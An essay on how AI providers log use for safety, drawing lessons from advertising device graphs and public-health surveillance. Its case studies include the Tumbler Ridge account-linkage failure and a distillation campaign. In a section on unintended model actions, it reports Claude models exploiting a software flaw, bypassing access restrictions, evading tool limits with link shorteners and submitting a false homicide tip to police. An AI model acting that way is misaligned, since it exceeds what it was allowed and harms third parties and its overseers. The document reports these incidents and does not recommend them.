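# What advertising device graphs can teach about logging AI use for safety

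## What device graphs, AI safety logs and public-health surveillance are

A device graph is a stored map of which digital identifiers a company believes belong to the same person or household. An identifier is any string that stands for a browser, device, account or person, such as a cookie in a laptop's browser or the advertising ID that a phone's operating system issues. Advertising companies have built these maps since about 2010. Without one, an advertiser would count somebody who sees its advert on television and buys the product on a phone as two different people.

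Companies that provide AI systems keep records of how people use their chatbots and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision), partly to catch misuse. A person whose account they close may come back under another. Deciding whether the two accounts belong to the same person is similar to a problem advertisers have worked on for about fifteen years, with mixed results. Public-health agencies have handled sensitive records about people for much longer than either group, and have had to decide who may see a record and for what purpose.

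### How a device graph works

A graph, in the mathematical sense used here, is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between them. Malloy, Cahn and Koller (2020), in *Digital Contact Tracing Using IP Colocation*, write it as *G* = (*V*, *E*). Each node in *V* is one identifier. Each edge in *E* is a triple (*i*, *j*, *w*), where *i* and *j* are identifiers and *w* is a weight for how strongly the evidence links them. A clustering algorithm then divides the nodes into groups with many edges inside them and few between them, and the company treats each group as a person or a household.

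The trade publication PPC Land points out that a laptop's cookie and a phone's advertising ID come from separate systems and have no key in common, so whoever builds the graph has to judge whether to draw an edge between them.

Malloy and colleagues built a device graph from six weeks of US internet traffic in early 2020, using data from Comscore, an audience-measurement company. The graph had 1.17 billion identifiers, about three and a half for every US resident, and 6.19 billion edges. What a cluster represents depends on the minimum edge weight the analyst sets. With a high cutoff, clusters are small and correspond roughly to one person's identifiers. As the cutoff falls, they grow into households, and then into circles of relatives, friends and co-workers. The cutoff that Malloy and colleagues chose for households kept about a sixth of the edges.

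Their method also puts every identifier into exactly one cluster. When each cluster is meant to represent one person, the method therefore assigns a tablet shared by a couple to only one of them, along with the other's browsing.

Edges come from two kinds of evidence. A deterministic link is based on an identifier observed on both devices, usually a login. If a woman signs in to the same shop on her phone and her laptop, the shop knows that both devices use her account. It can share this link with an advertising network by sending a hashed email address, which is a random-looking string that a mathematical function produces from the address. The same address always produces the same string, so the network can match the devices without seeing the address.

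A probabilistic link is an inference from patterns. *Cross-Device Tracking* (2017), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives an example. A smartphone shares an internet address with one computer during office hours and with another in the evening, and an advertising platform concludes that all three devices belong to one person. This inference relies on IP colocation, the appearance of two identifiers at the same internet (IP) address at about the same time. A platform can also make a similar guess about two phones that visit the same unusual combination of websites. Many companies combine the methods, and some use a small set of login data to train the model that infers the links.

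Either method can make a false link, which joins the records of different people, or miss a link, which leaves one person's records apart. Precision is the share of asserted links that are right, and recall is the share of real links that the company finds. In *A Privacy Analysis of Cross-device Tracking*, Zimmeck, Li and colleagues (2017) matched phones to desktop computers for 126 internet users, using IP addresses and browsing history. They reached an F-1 score of 0.91. F-1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.

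Commercial data appear much less accurate. *Identity Infrastructure 2.0* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Innovative Media Measurement (CIMM), an advertising-industry body, reports that matches between hashed email addresses and postal addresses are about 51% accurate on average. The two figures measure different kinds of link, and matching among 126 people leaves far fewer chances for error than matching across a country's population. Still, a method that does well in a small study may do much worse at full scale. CIMM also warns that "deterministic" describes how a company made a link and does not guarantee that the link is correct. For example, a shared login proves that two devices used one account, but not that one person held both.

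### What advertisers do with it, and where it came from

If a consumer sees an advert for shoes on her work computer and buys them on her phone, a device graph lets the advertiser credit the sale to the advert (attribution), stop showing her the shoes (frequency capping) and offer her a matching belt instead. The advertiser can also count her as one viewer when it reports how many people the campaign reached. Outside advertising, records of a person's devices can serve as a kind of safety log. The FTC's staff noted that a bank that knows which devices normally open an account can ask for extra proof of identity when an unfamiliar one appears.

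PPC Land dates the trade to 2010, when Kamakshi Sivaramakrishnan founded the company that became Drawbridge and Are Traasdahl founded Tapad, though AdExchanger's *LinkedIn To Snap Up Drawbridge In Odd-Couple Pairing* dates Drawbridge to 2011. Both firms sold probabilistic matching to advertisers who wanted an alternative to Google's and Facebook's login data. In 2015 Drawbridge helped run a public contest in which 340 teams tried to link cookies to devices, and that November the FTC held the workshop that led to its 2017 report. Larger companies then bought the independent firms. LinkedIn bought Drawbridge in 2019, and Experian, best known for credit records, bought Tapad for about $280 million in 2020 (Experian, 2020). The seller, the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, had paid $360 million for Tapad less than five years earlier, according to AdExchanger's *Telenor Sells Tapad To Experian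 For $280 Million* (2020). The consolidation continued on 2 November 2026, when the advertising group Publicis closed its purchase of LiveRamp, whose matching service several of Publicis's rivals also use (Rijo, 2026, *Publicis acquires LiveRamp, the data hub its agency rivals rely on*). To protect competition, the FTC (2026) had required, among other conditions, that LiveRamp stay neutral towards those rivals' clients.

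The identifiers in a device graph are pseudonyms, although vendors often call them anonymous. A pseudonym is a code that replaces a name but still separates one person's records from everyone else's. Re-identification means identifying the person a record describes, which is easy in advertising. According to *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022), a large data-broker industry exists to tie mobile advertising IDs to real names, home addresses and phone numbers.

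### What an AI provider's safety log can hold

A safety log is the set of records of AI use that a provider keeps to detect, investigate or count misuse and incidents. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) shows roughly what data such a log can draw on. The company collects account data (name, contact details, date of birth, payment information) and content (prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and data from services the user has connected). It also collects the IP address, the browser and its settings, the time of each request, device identifiers and a rough location. It reserves the right to use all of this data to combat fraud and misuse, and to monitor any content for that purpose. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists the same fields.

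The provider also adds its own assessments to the data that arrives from the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by level of risk. The output of such a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories, becomes another field in the log. For people who reach the model through another company's app and so have no OpenAI account, OpenAI recommends that the developer send a "safety identifier" with each request, a stable code made by hashing the user's email address or internal ID. This pseudonym lets OpenAI see that the same person sent a string of worrying requests, and block that person instead of the whole app, without needing to learn the person's name.

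Records of AI agents need additional fields because agents take actions as well as answer questions. A useful record of an agent's step includes the tool it used, what it used the tool on and the result. The table shows two invented records, one of a conversation and one of an agent's action.

| Field | Chatbot conversation | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Account | User 58213; name, email address, date of birth and card on file | User 90447; paid personal plan |
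| Time | 14 March, 23:52 | 2 April, 10:17 |
| Network and device | 203.0.113.24; phone; Leeds area | 198.51.100.7; laptop; Denver area |
| Content | Asks whether the pills in her son's drawer are oxycodone and how many would be dangerous; attaches a photograph | Asks the agent to free up space in the family's shared cloud storage |
| Classifier scores | Self-harm 0.41; illegal drugs 0.37 | Destructive action 0.88 |
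| What the system did | Gave emergency advice and a helpline number | Listed the folders; deleted one that held her brother's only copies of his tax records; reported success |
| Follow-up | None | User complained the next day; staff opened an investigation |

Safety staff search a log like this for three kinds of incident. Someone may have misused the model, for instance to write fraudulent messages. Something the model told a user may have harmed them. Or the model may have done something nobody intended, as with the deleted folder. The account holder is a suspect only in cases of misuse. The woman in Denver made an ordinary request, and an engineer trying to prevent another deletion needs the model's version and its sequence of steps far more than her name.

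The conversation in Leeds may not be an incident. A worried mother could have written it, or someone who was planning to take the pills and pretended to be asking about a son. Two middling scores aren't enough to tell which. The record is also about a boy who may never have opened an account and hasn't agreed to anything.

### Public-health surveillance as a source of safeguards

Public-health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data to detect and control disease. In many countries, the law requires doctors and laboratories to report cases of certain infections, such as tuberculosis and measles, to a health department. The report often includes the patient's name, because staff may have to find the patient and warn people who may have been exposed. The department normally collects these reports without asking the patient's permission, and also uses them to count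 cases and watch for unusual rises.

Public-health surveillance is a better model for a safety log than advertising is, because neither surveillance nor a safety log can rely on individual consent. An advertiser can, in principle, ask people whether they want to be in its graph and leave out those who refuse. A health department that did so would lose some of the cases it most needs to know about. An AI provider has much the same problem, because somebody who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud will not agree to let the provider look for fraud. If collecting data without individual consent is justified here, it is because doing so protects other people, and the safeguards have to come from something other than individual choice. Health agencies have experience with such safeguards, but they also have a public mandate, which a private company does not gain by copying their procedures.

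In 2020, Malloy and colleagues proposed that health officials use advertising device graphs to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19, assuming that devices on the same Wi-Fi network have owners in the same room. Their graph worked well as a measure of national behaviour. It showed fewer links between households as Americans stayed at home, with the sharpest separation in the week beginning 12 April. The case for tracing individuals is weaker. Malloy and colleagues conceded that matching devices by shared IP address produces more false positives than tracing by satellite positioning or Bluetooth, but suggested that scale may make up for it. Scale lets some errors cancel out in a national trend, but it doesn't prevent a false warning to someone who used the same café's Wi-Fi as an infected stranger.

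### Where the practices differ

Safety logs differ from device graphs in two main ways. AI providers usually have logins, so they rely less on inference to link activity to the same person, but their logs reveal more about people because they contain what those people wrote.

Logins do not always identify the person using a chatbot. Some people use one without signing in, others reach it through a developer who sends no safety identifier, and family members share accounts. Logins help least with the people safety staff most want to find, because someone who expects a ban can open a second account. OpenAI tells developers to guard against this. People also make themselves harder to track in advertising, but mostly without trying to evade a particular company. The FTC's staff cited surveys in which 30% to almost 50% of internet users deleted their cookies every month, which makes device graphs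 less accurate. A banned user who returns is trying to evade a specific provider and can learn from each failed attempt. Provider staff therefore have to rely on error-prone inference in the cases where the stakes are highest.

An advertising record can reveal intimate information. The FTC's staff described a teenager who has not told her parents that she is gay, and whose browsing on her own phone affects the adverts on the household computer. Her parents would have to infer this from the adverts, whereas people tell a chatbot such things directly, with names and circumstances.

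Mistakes also harm different people, and to different degrees. A false link in advertising mostly wastes the advertiser's money, although the teenager's case is a serious exception. A false link in a safety log can cut somebody off from a service, and according to OpenAI's developer guide, the company cannot currently unblock an individual safety identifier.

| | Advertising device graph | AI safety log | Public-health surveillance |
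|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | Advertising networks, data brokers and measurement firms, mostly unknown to the person | The AI provider, sometimes through a developer's app | Health departments, from doctors and laboratories |
| Do people log in? | Often to a shop or website, rarely to the firm that builds the graph | Usually | No, but patients normally give their names at the clinic |
| How much does the content reveal? | Sites, apps, viewing and purchases, from which others can infer health or sexuality | The person's own words and files, often about other people too | A diagnosis and personal details, with little beyond the illness |
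| Do the people sought try to hide? | Seldom from one company in particular, though many delete cookies or block adverts | Those who misuse the system often do; harmed users generally do not | Mostly not, though some avoid testing |
| Who bears the cost of an error? | The advertiser for a wasted advert; a household member for an exposed secret | The user whom the provider wrongly blocks or reports; the victims of misuse that it misses | The patient whom staff wrongly identify as a case; the contacts whom nobody warns |

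## Deciding which safety questions need records linked to a person

The engineer who investigates the deleted tax records in Denver can do most of that work without knowing whose account it was. Staff who have just banned someone for writing about violence start from the same log, but they need to know whether that person has signed up again, so they have to join records that the engineer can leave separate.

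An AI provider can start with a safety question and link only the records needed to answer it. Device-graph companies rarely decide which questions need linked records, because they link everyone they can in advance and find uses for the links afterwards.

### A ladder of linkage

The table lists six degrees of linkage, roughly from least to most revealing. Each row gives a question that staff need that degree of linkage to answer, and a similar question that they can answer with less. "Actor" here means the person or organisation that controls an account.

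| What staff join | A question that needs it | A question that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: counts only | Did the share of conversations with a high self-harm score rise this month? | Does the new model refuse a fixed list of dangerous requests? (Staff can test this without any user's records.) |
| The messages of a single conversation | Did the model give the user in Leeds safe advice about the pills? | How often do people ask about overdoses? (Counts are enough.) |
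| One account's conversations over time | Has a user's talk of violence become more specific over several weeks? | Did the model state a wrong dose in one answer? (The conversation is enough.) |
| Several accounts of one actor | Has a banned user come back under another account? | Has an account broken the same rule five times? (That account's history is enough.) |
| An account and a named person | Whom should the police visit? | Should the provider close the account? (A pseudonym is enough.) |
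| The same actor's accounts at several companies | Did a fraud ring that one provider banned move to another? | Are fraudsters elsewhere using the same new trick? (A description of the trick is enough.) |

The rungs of this ladder don't always build on each other. Staff can put a name to one account without finding any other accounts its owner holds, and two companies can compare coded identifiers without either learning a name. Counting conversations requires no linkage, but counting people requires a code that keeps each user's conversations together, at least until the count is finished.

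Staff should therefore link records only as far as the question requires. They should write the question down before linking any records, because almost any link looks useful once it exists. They can then ask whether they would act differently without the link. For example, if the provider would close an account regardless of who owns it, staff don't need the owner's name to make that decision.

The rule also limits how many people a search covers. Giving the police an account holder's name is about the most revealing kind of linkage, but it affects only that person, and everyone else's records can stay unchanged. A device graph covers almost everyone, including people nobody has a question about.

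One reason to limit linking is that some links will be wrong, and a later section covers how many. Another is that even correct links make a record more revealing to anyone who later obtains it, including people the provider never meant to show it to.

### A campaign spread over 24,000 accounts

Some questions do require linking many accounts. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Their aim was distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objected because the accounts broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, and because a model built this way may lack the original's safeguards, such as those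 against helping someone make a biological weapon.

The pattern in these campaigns became clear only when variations on one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Nobody could have found the campaigns by reading conversations one at a time. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with real data, which thousands of honest users might also ask. Looking at one account would not have helped much either, because accounts across all three campaigns averaged under 700 exchanges, which a busy software developer could easily exceed. Moonshot's accounts were an exception, since there were only hundreds of them and they must have averaged thousands of exchanges each.

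Staff could have noticed suspicious activity by counting near-identical prompts, without linking any records, but the count alone could not have confirmed a campaign. It would also rise if a popular online course told its students to paste in the same data-analyst prompt. To tell the students from a campaign, staff have to find out whether one actor controls the accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. More generally, it compared IP addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. MiniMax's campaign provided unusually good evidence of common control while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which unrelated customers would be unlikely to do together.

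That is enough linkage to justify closing the accounts. Anthropic also wanted to know which companies were responsible, so it used data about individuals. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. A provider needs this kind of evidence to accuse a company publicly or to ask a government to act. But Anthropic had commercial and political reasons for wanting it as well as safety reasons. The three companies are its competitors, and in the same announcement it used the findings to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. Writing down the question before linking the records would at least show which of these purposes the linkage served.

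Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions but published neither the underlying records nor an error rate, so outsiders cannot check them. The attributions are plausible because different kinds of evidence agreed, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. These indicators may be enough to determine whether a campaign extends beyond one provider, without using anyone's conversations.

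The meaning of "one actor" is also unclear. The three companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced those that Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An investigator who links those accounts can conclude that one reseller controls them, but not that everyone whose prompts passed through them worked for an AI company. The household clusters that Malloy and colleagues built from shared internet addresses have the same weakness.

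### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, explained what had happened in a 26 February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI.

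According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for referral at the time. After the shooting, when her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account and gave it to the police. OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who return, but it had missed her. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, writes of "various accounts" after the ban, but O'Leary's letter mentions only one.

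Two things went wrong, and better linkage would have helped with only one of them.

OpenAI missed a link between accounts belonging to one person. O'Leary did not explain why the detection system failed or how the name led staff to the second account, but OpenAI evidently held enough data to find it once staff had a reason to look. A name is a poor search term in a service with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom share names, so the news reports may have helped mainly by giving staff a reason to search thoroughly for this user. The ban eight months earlier was already a good reason to do so. Had the system worked, OpenAI could have closed the second account, and its reviewers would have had more conversations to judge and known that she had returned. Nobody can say whether they would then have called the police.

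OpenAI needed no further link to decide whether to refer the first account, because it had the account and its staff had reviewed it. O'Leary's letter is the best evidence that data was not the obstacle. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria, so the change in criteria is enough to reverse the decision without any new data.

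Some staff may have reached that conclusion at the time. According to Giansante, employees debated the case, and some urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities. McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the people now suing OpenAI claim two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the authorities. No court has tested that claim yet.

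A referral would have required a name, or details the police could use to find one. That is a high degree of linkage, but only for one account that people had already read and judged. If OpenAI had responded to the shooting by linking all its users' accounts to one another, it might have caught the second account, but it would also have exposed hundreds of millions of people to false links, and the referral decision would have been the same. The letter commits OpenAI to something narrower: a stronger system for repeat violators that prioritizes "the highest risk offenders", and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated detectors use. That is closer to the rule, though O'Leary gave no figures to show whether the new system works.

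#### What regulators and courts have done since

Official proceedings have so far revealed little about why OpenAI missed the link. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia (OIPC) asked the company about its policies, its practices and its chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar. La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not comply. The OIPC opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The OIPC announced this challenge on 27 October.

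Even if the commissioner wins, the investigation may not explain the second account. La Presse Canadienne described it as an inquiry into how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, and whether that use is appropriate when the replies might influence someone's behaviour. An investigator could answer much of that from the conversations and the company's policies, without working out which accounts belonged to the same person.

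The lawsuits focus on the referral, alleging that OpenAI should have warned the police after its system flagged the first account. Thirty of them followed the collapse of mediation in early September, which the province's premier, David Eby, blamed on OpenAI (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit later that month, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). McIntyre counted 41 suits by 19 November, from victims' families, survivors, the province and the local school district. OpenAI has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. It argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, which the next section discusses, and that the US constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects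 books.

The latest ruling matters to anyone designing a log. OpenAI had tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, with narrow exceptions such as tactical advice and guidance on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and a US statute that restricts disclosure of electronic communications. Corley found that the reference to provincial law was too vague and that OpenAI had not shown that the US statute applied to ChatGPT.

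This was an extreme case. The user was dead, the press had already published parts of the conversations, and the judge noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that courts will publish ordinary users' chats. But OpenAI wanted to withhold the record and lost, so a provider that links a name to a conversation cannot promise that only its safety staff will read the two together.

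The Canadian Press quotes Corley as describing ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health as a central issue in the cases. This part of the ruling tends to get less attention than the dispute over police referrals. To find out whether the model answered such a user badly, researchers need the conversations and what she wrote about her age and state of mind, but not her identity.

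### A false police tip with no user behind it

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude did things nobody intended, either in tests or in use by the company's own staff. None of them involved a suspicious user. In some cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

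In the best-documented incident, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and suggested that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It posed as a witness who recalled a person "matching the description", although the page gave no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

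To work out what happened, an investigator needs the model's version, its instructions, the page it visited, the text it submitted and the time. The wording of the instructions matters most, because the gap in them helps to explain the false tip. Somebody also has to identify the website's owner to send a warning. None of this requires identifying a user, so a device graph would not have helped.

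Anthropic did not read its own log soon enough. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing the local television station 6abc, dates the discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

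If the same incident happened in a customer's account, the investigation would again involve a person, but only to a limited extent. Staff would want to know whether the customer had asked for a false tip, which they could learn from the conversation and the agent's steps. They might also need to contact the customer, as they would in Denver. One person on the support team can look up the address to do that, and the engineers who study the failure can work from a copy of the record without it.

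### Whether the links can wait

The rule depends on staff knowing their question in time, and often they don't. A critic can argue that nobody knows in advance which account will matter, so a provider that waits for a reason to link records will find the evidence gone. Van Rootselaar's second account, for example, presumably looked like any other new account when she opened it.

Anthropic's experience gives this objection some weight. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch of relevant transcripts, which in August turned out to include a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million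 transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had selected for signs of internet access, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after three months, it would have lost the records of the January incident before anyone knew to look for them.

That argument supports keeping records, but a provider can keep records without linking them to people. The kinds of transcript that Anthropic lists come mostly from tests and training, so storing them for a long time has little effect on users' privacy. Storing customers' conversations affects their privacy more, as does storing the addresses and payment details that would connect one customer's accounts.

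For safety questions that need linked records, a provider can store the identifiers needed to link them and make the links only when a specific question arises. It would encrypt network, device and payment identifiers, store them apart from the conversations and delete them after a fixed period. Most staff could not open them. To find out, for example, whether a group of accounts was sending near-identical prompts under common control, authorised staff would decrypt the identifiers for those accounts alone, link the records and note why they had done so.

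Linking on demand needs a small change for banned users, because the provider knows from the time of the ban that it must watch for the person's return. It can keep the banned account's identifiers on a short list, compare each new account with the list, and store no link where there is no match. A serious ban should trigger this search. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI found the second account through a kind of linking on demand, but only after a news report prompted the search, when eight people had already died.

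This arrangement has drawbacks. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so an expiry date of 30 or 90 days would have made the records useless unless OpenAI kept the banned user's identifiers longer than other people's. Comparing every new account with a list also means checking everyone, even if most of the comparisons leave no record. A court can order sealed data to be disclosed for as long as it exists, which is a reason to delete it on time. None of the three cases tested a system of this kind, so the argument for it is based on how it would work rather than on measured results.

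Unsealing records only after a ban or an alarm would also miss a person who divides a plan among several accounts without triggering either. A graph of all users might catch that person, but it would link everyone else as well. Staff would still have to pick out one dangerous cluster of accounts from millions of harmless ones, many of them households that share an internet address.

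## Establishing the right to collect: notice, consent and public duty

A provider that seals its users' identifiers and links them only after an alarm still collects them from everyone, including the great majority who will never set one off. Advertising companies also collect identifiers from everyone, and they have mostly relied on privacy policies and opt-outs, which they treat as a form of consent. This has worked badly even in advertising, where a company that respects a refusal loses little more than the chance to target an advert.

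### What consent amounted to in advertising

For the 2015 workshop on cross-device tracking, FTC staff tested how much an ordinary person could find out about the practice. They visited the 20 most popular websites in each of five categories, such as news and shopping, from two virtual computers that shared an internet address. They went through all 100 sites twice on each computer, logging in on the first pass wherever a site allowed it.

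Both computers connected to 861 of the same third-party domains, which belong to someone other than the site's owner. Advertising and analytics companies ran most of them. One company can run several domains, and the 100 most common belonged to 64 companies. Whoever ran one of these domains could have guessed from the shared address that the same person or household used both computers. Sixteen sites also sent third parties a username or email address, sometimes hashed, which is enough for a deterministic link.

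Staff could not tell whether any company linked the two computers, because companies match devices on their own servers. The study therefore measures the opportunity for cross-device tracking, not how often it happened. It still casts doubt on consent, because if researchers who recorded the traffic could not tell whether a site's partners were linking the computers, ordinary visitors could not have known what they had supposedly agreed to.

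Privacy policies gave users little notice of cross-device tracking. Only three of the 100 sites had a policy that explicitly mentioned cross-device tracking by third parties, and two of those sites shared an owner and a policy. Seventy-three claimed broader rights over "non-personally identifiable" data, such as cookies and IP addresses, than over names and email addresses. Yet a shared IP address is the usual starting point for linking devices probabilistically.

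Sixty-seven policies pointed visitors to opt-out schemes run by trade bodies. These schemes bind only their members, and neither of the two main ones covered more than six of the ten third-party services that staff encountered most often. They also restrict only ad targeting, so a company can keep linking a person's devices for research, analytics or security after that person opts out.

In 2017 one of the trade bodies, the Digital Advertising Alliance, began to enforce a stricter rule. If a woman opts out on her phone, members may not use data from the phone to choose adverts for her laptop, or the reverse. She still has to opt out on each device. FTC staff accepted that a single opt-out for all devices would be difficult. A company might not realise that a tablet she rarely uses is hers, or it might attribute somebody else's device to her and opt that person out too. To apply her opt-out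 everywhere, the company would need an accurate graph of her devices, even though she doesn't want it to have one.

Some opt-outs did not do what companies claimed. The FTC alleged that ScanScout, an online advertising company, told people they could change their browser settings to stop its tracking, even though it used Flash cookies, which those settings did not affect.

People can use even a working opt-out only if they know there is something to refuse. PPC Land describes an example from the technical standard for online advertising auctions. When someone turns on an internet-connected television, the publisher can use the household's IP address and a device graph to find the advertising ID of an Apple device in the same home, then add that ID to its request for an advert. The device's owner may be in another room, or may be a lodger who never uses the television. Nobody has asked the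 owner anything, and the boy in Leeds is in a similar position.

#### How European courts and regulators responded

European law sets a higher standard, and much of the advertising industry has failed to meet it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, consent has to be specific, informed and freely given. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it ruled that Meta's commercial interest in personalised advertising did not entitle it to combine Facebook users' data with their activity on other sites and apps without their consent. The same year, the French data protection regulator fined Criteo, an advertising company that tracks shoppers across websites, €40 million, partly because it could not show that they had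 consented.

These decisions made it harder to treat silence as consent, but they did not end tracking by IP address. According to PPC Land, Google dropped its ban on fingerprinting in February 2025 and extended adverts based on IP addresses to publishers in the European Economic Area in August 2026. Fingerprinting means recognising a device by its technical characteristics, which users cannot clear as they clear cookies. The UK's privacy regulator had called Google's change irresponsible.

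Consent counts only if people can refuse, and users cannot refuse a safety log if the provider intends to look for fraud whatever they answer. A better consent banner would not solve this problem, and the provider should not pretend to offer a choice.

### What AI users learn about safety review

OpenAI has become more explicit about monitoring. The 1 April version of its *Korea privacy policy* (OpenAI, 2026) listed preventing fraud and misuse as a reason for using personal data, but did not mention reading conversations. The current version adds a clause on monitoring content, which the company's US policy also contains. The practice probably predates the clause, because OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* also mentions using data to prevent harm to the user or others.

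Many chatbots let users opt out of having their conversations train future models. At Anthropic, opting out does not stop staff from reading those conversations, though a user could easily assume it does. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a record kept by a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic uses these for "model improvement" even after an opt-out, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research. The opt-out therefore doesn't completely end training, and users cannot tell in advance which conversations a classifier will flag.

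The exception for flagged conversations is older than the opt-out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that until September 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary users' conversations only if they had opted in. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already included the exception, but described using flagged conversations to detect breaches of its rules and enforce the rules, including by training models for its own safety team. "AI safety research" could cover much more than that.

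OpenAI's monitoring clause applies to "any Content", with no exception for people who have opted out of training. In 2025, Google told users of its Gemini apps that it would keep their chats for up to 72 hours even if they had switched off saved activity, partly to keep the service secure. So none of the three companies offered a training or history setting that also opted users out of safety review. They had good reason not to, since such a setting would be most useful to people who wanted to avoid detection, but users need to know that these settings don't exempt them from review.

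Chatbot users probably don't know how companies may use their conversations for safety review. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK in June and July 2024, all of whom used a chatbot at least once a week. It found that 54% did not know whether companies could use their data to improve models, and another 10% believed that companies did not. Only 14% knew that they could opt out, while 77% were unsure. The questions covered training, not safety review, and awareness may have risen since. But safety review gets less publicity than training, and people who don't know that they can opt out of training can hardly know what opting out doesn't cover.

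### The public-health argument for collecting without consent

According to the World Health Organization's guidelines on the ethics of public-health surveillance (WHO, 2017), individuals have an obligation to contribute their data when health officials need complete and reliable records and have put suitable protections in place. Under those conditions, officials are not ethically required to obtain informed consent. Everyone is likely to benefit from surveillance, so everyone has a duty to contribute, and if too many people opt out, the system may fail all of them.

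US law takes a similar approach. The HIPAA Privacy Rule restricts what hospitals and doctors may disclose about patients, but one exception, 45 CFR 164.512(b), lets them disclose health information without a patient's permission to a public-health authority that the law authorises to collect it (eCFR, *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*). That authority to collect has to come from another law, such as a state statute on infectious disease. According to *Public Health*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), hospitals must generally limit what they disclose to the minimum the purpose requires, unless another law dictates the content of the report.

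HIPAA does not cover most chatbot conversations, so an AI provider cannot simply invoke the exception. It can borrow the reasoning, though. WHO does not set it out as a formal argument, but a version that fits a safety log has four premises:

1. Some of the people whom detection seeks would opt out if they could.
2. The harm they do falls on other people.
3. Collecting the data is necessary to prevent that harm and proportionate to it.
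4. Whoever collects the data is accountable to the public.

If all four are true, the provider may collect the data without asking. A provider that can establish only some of them has a weaker case and may have to collect less.

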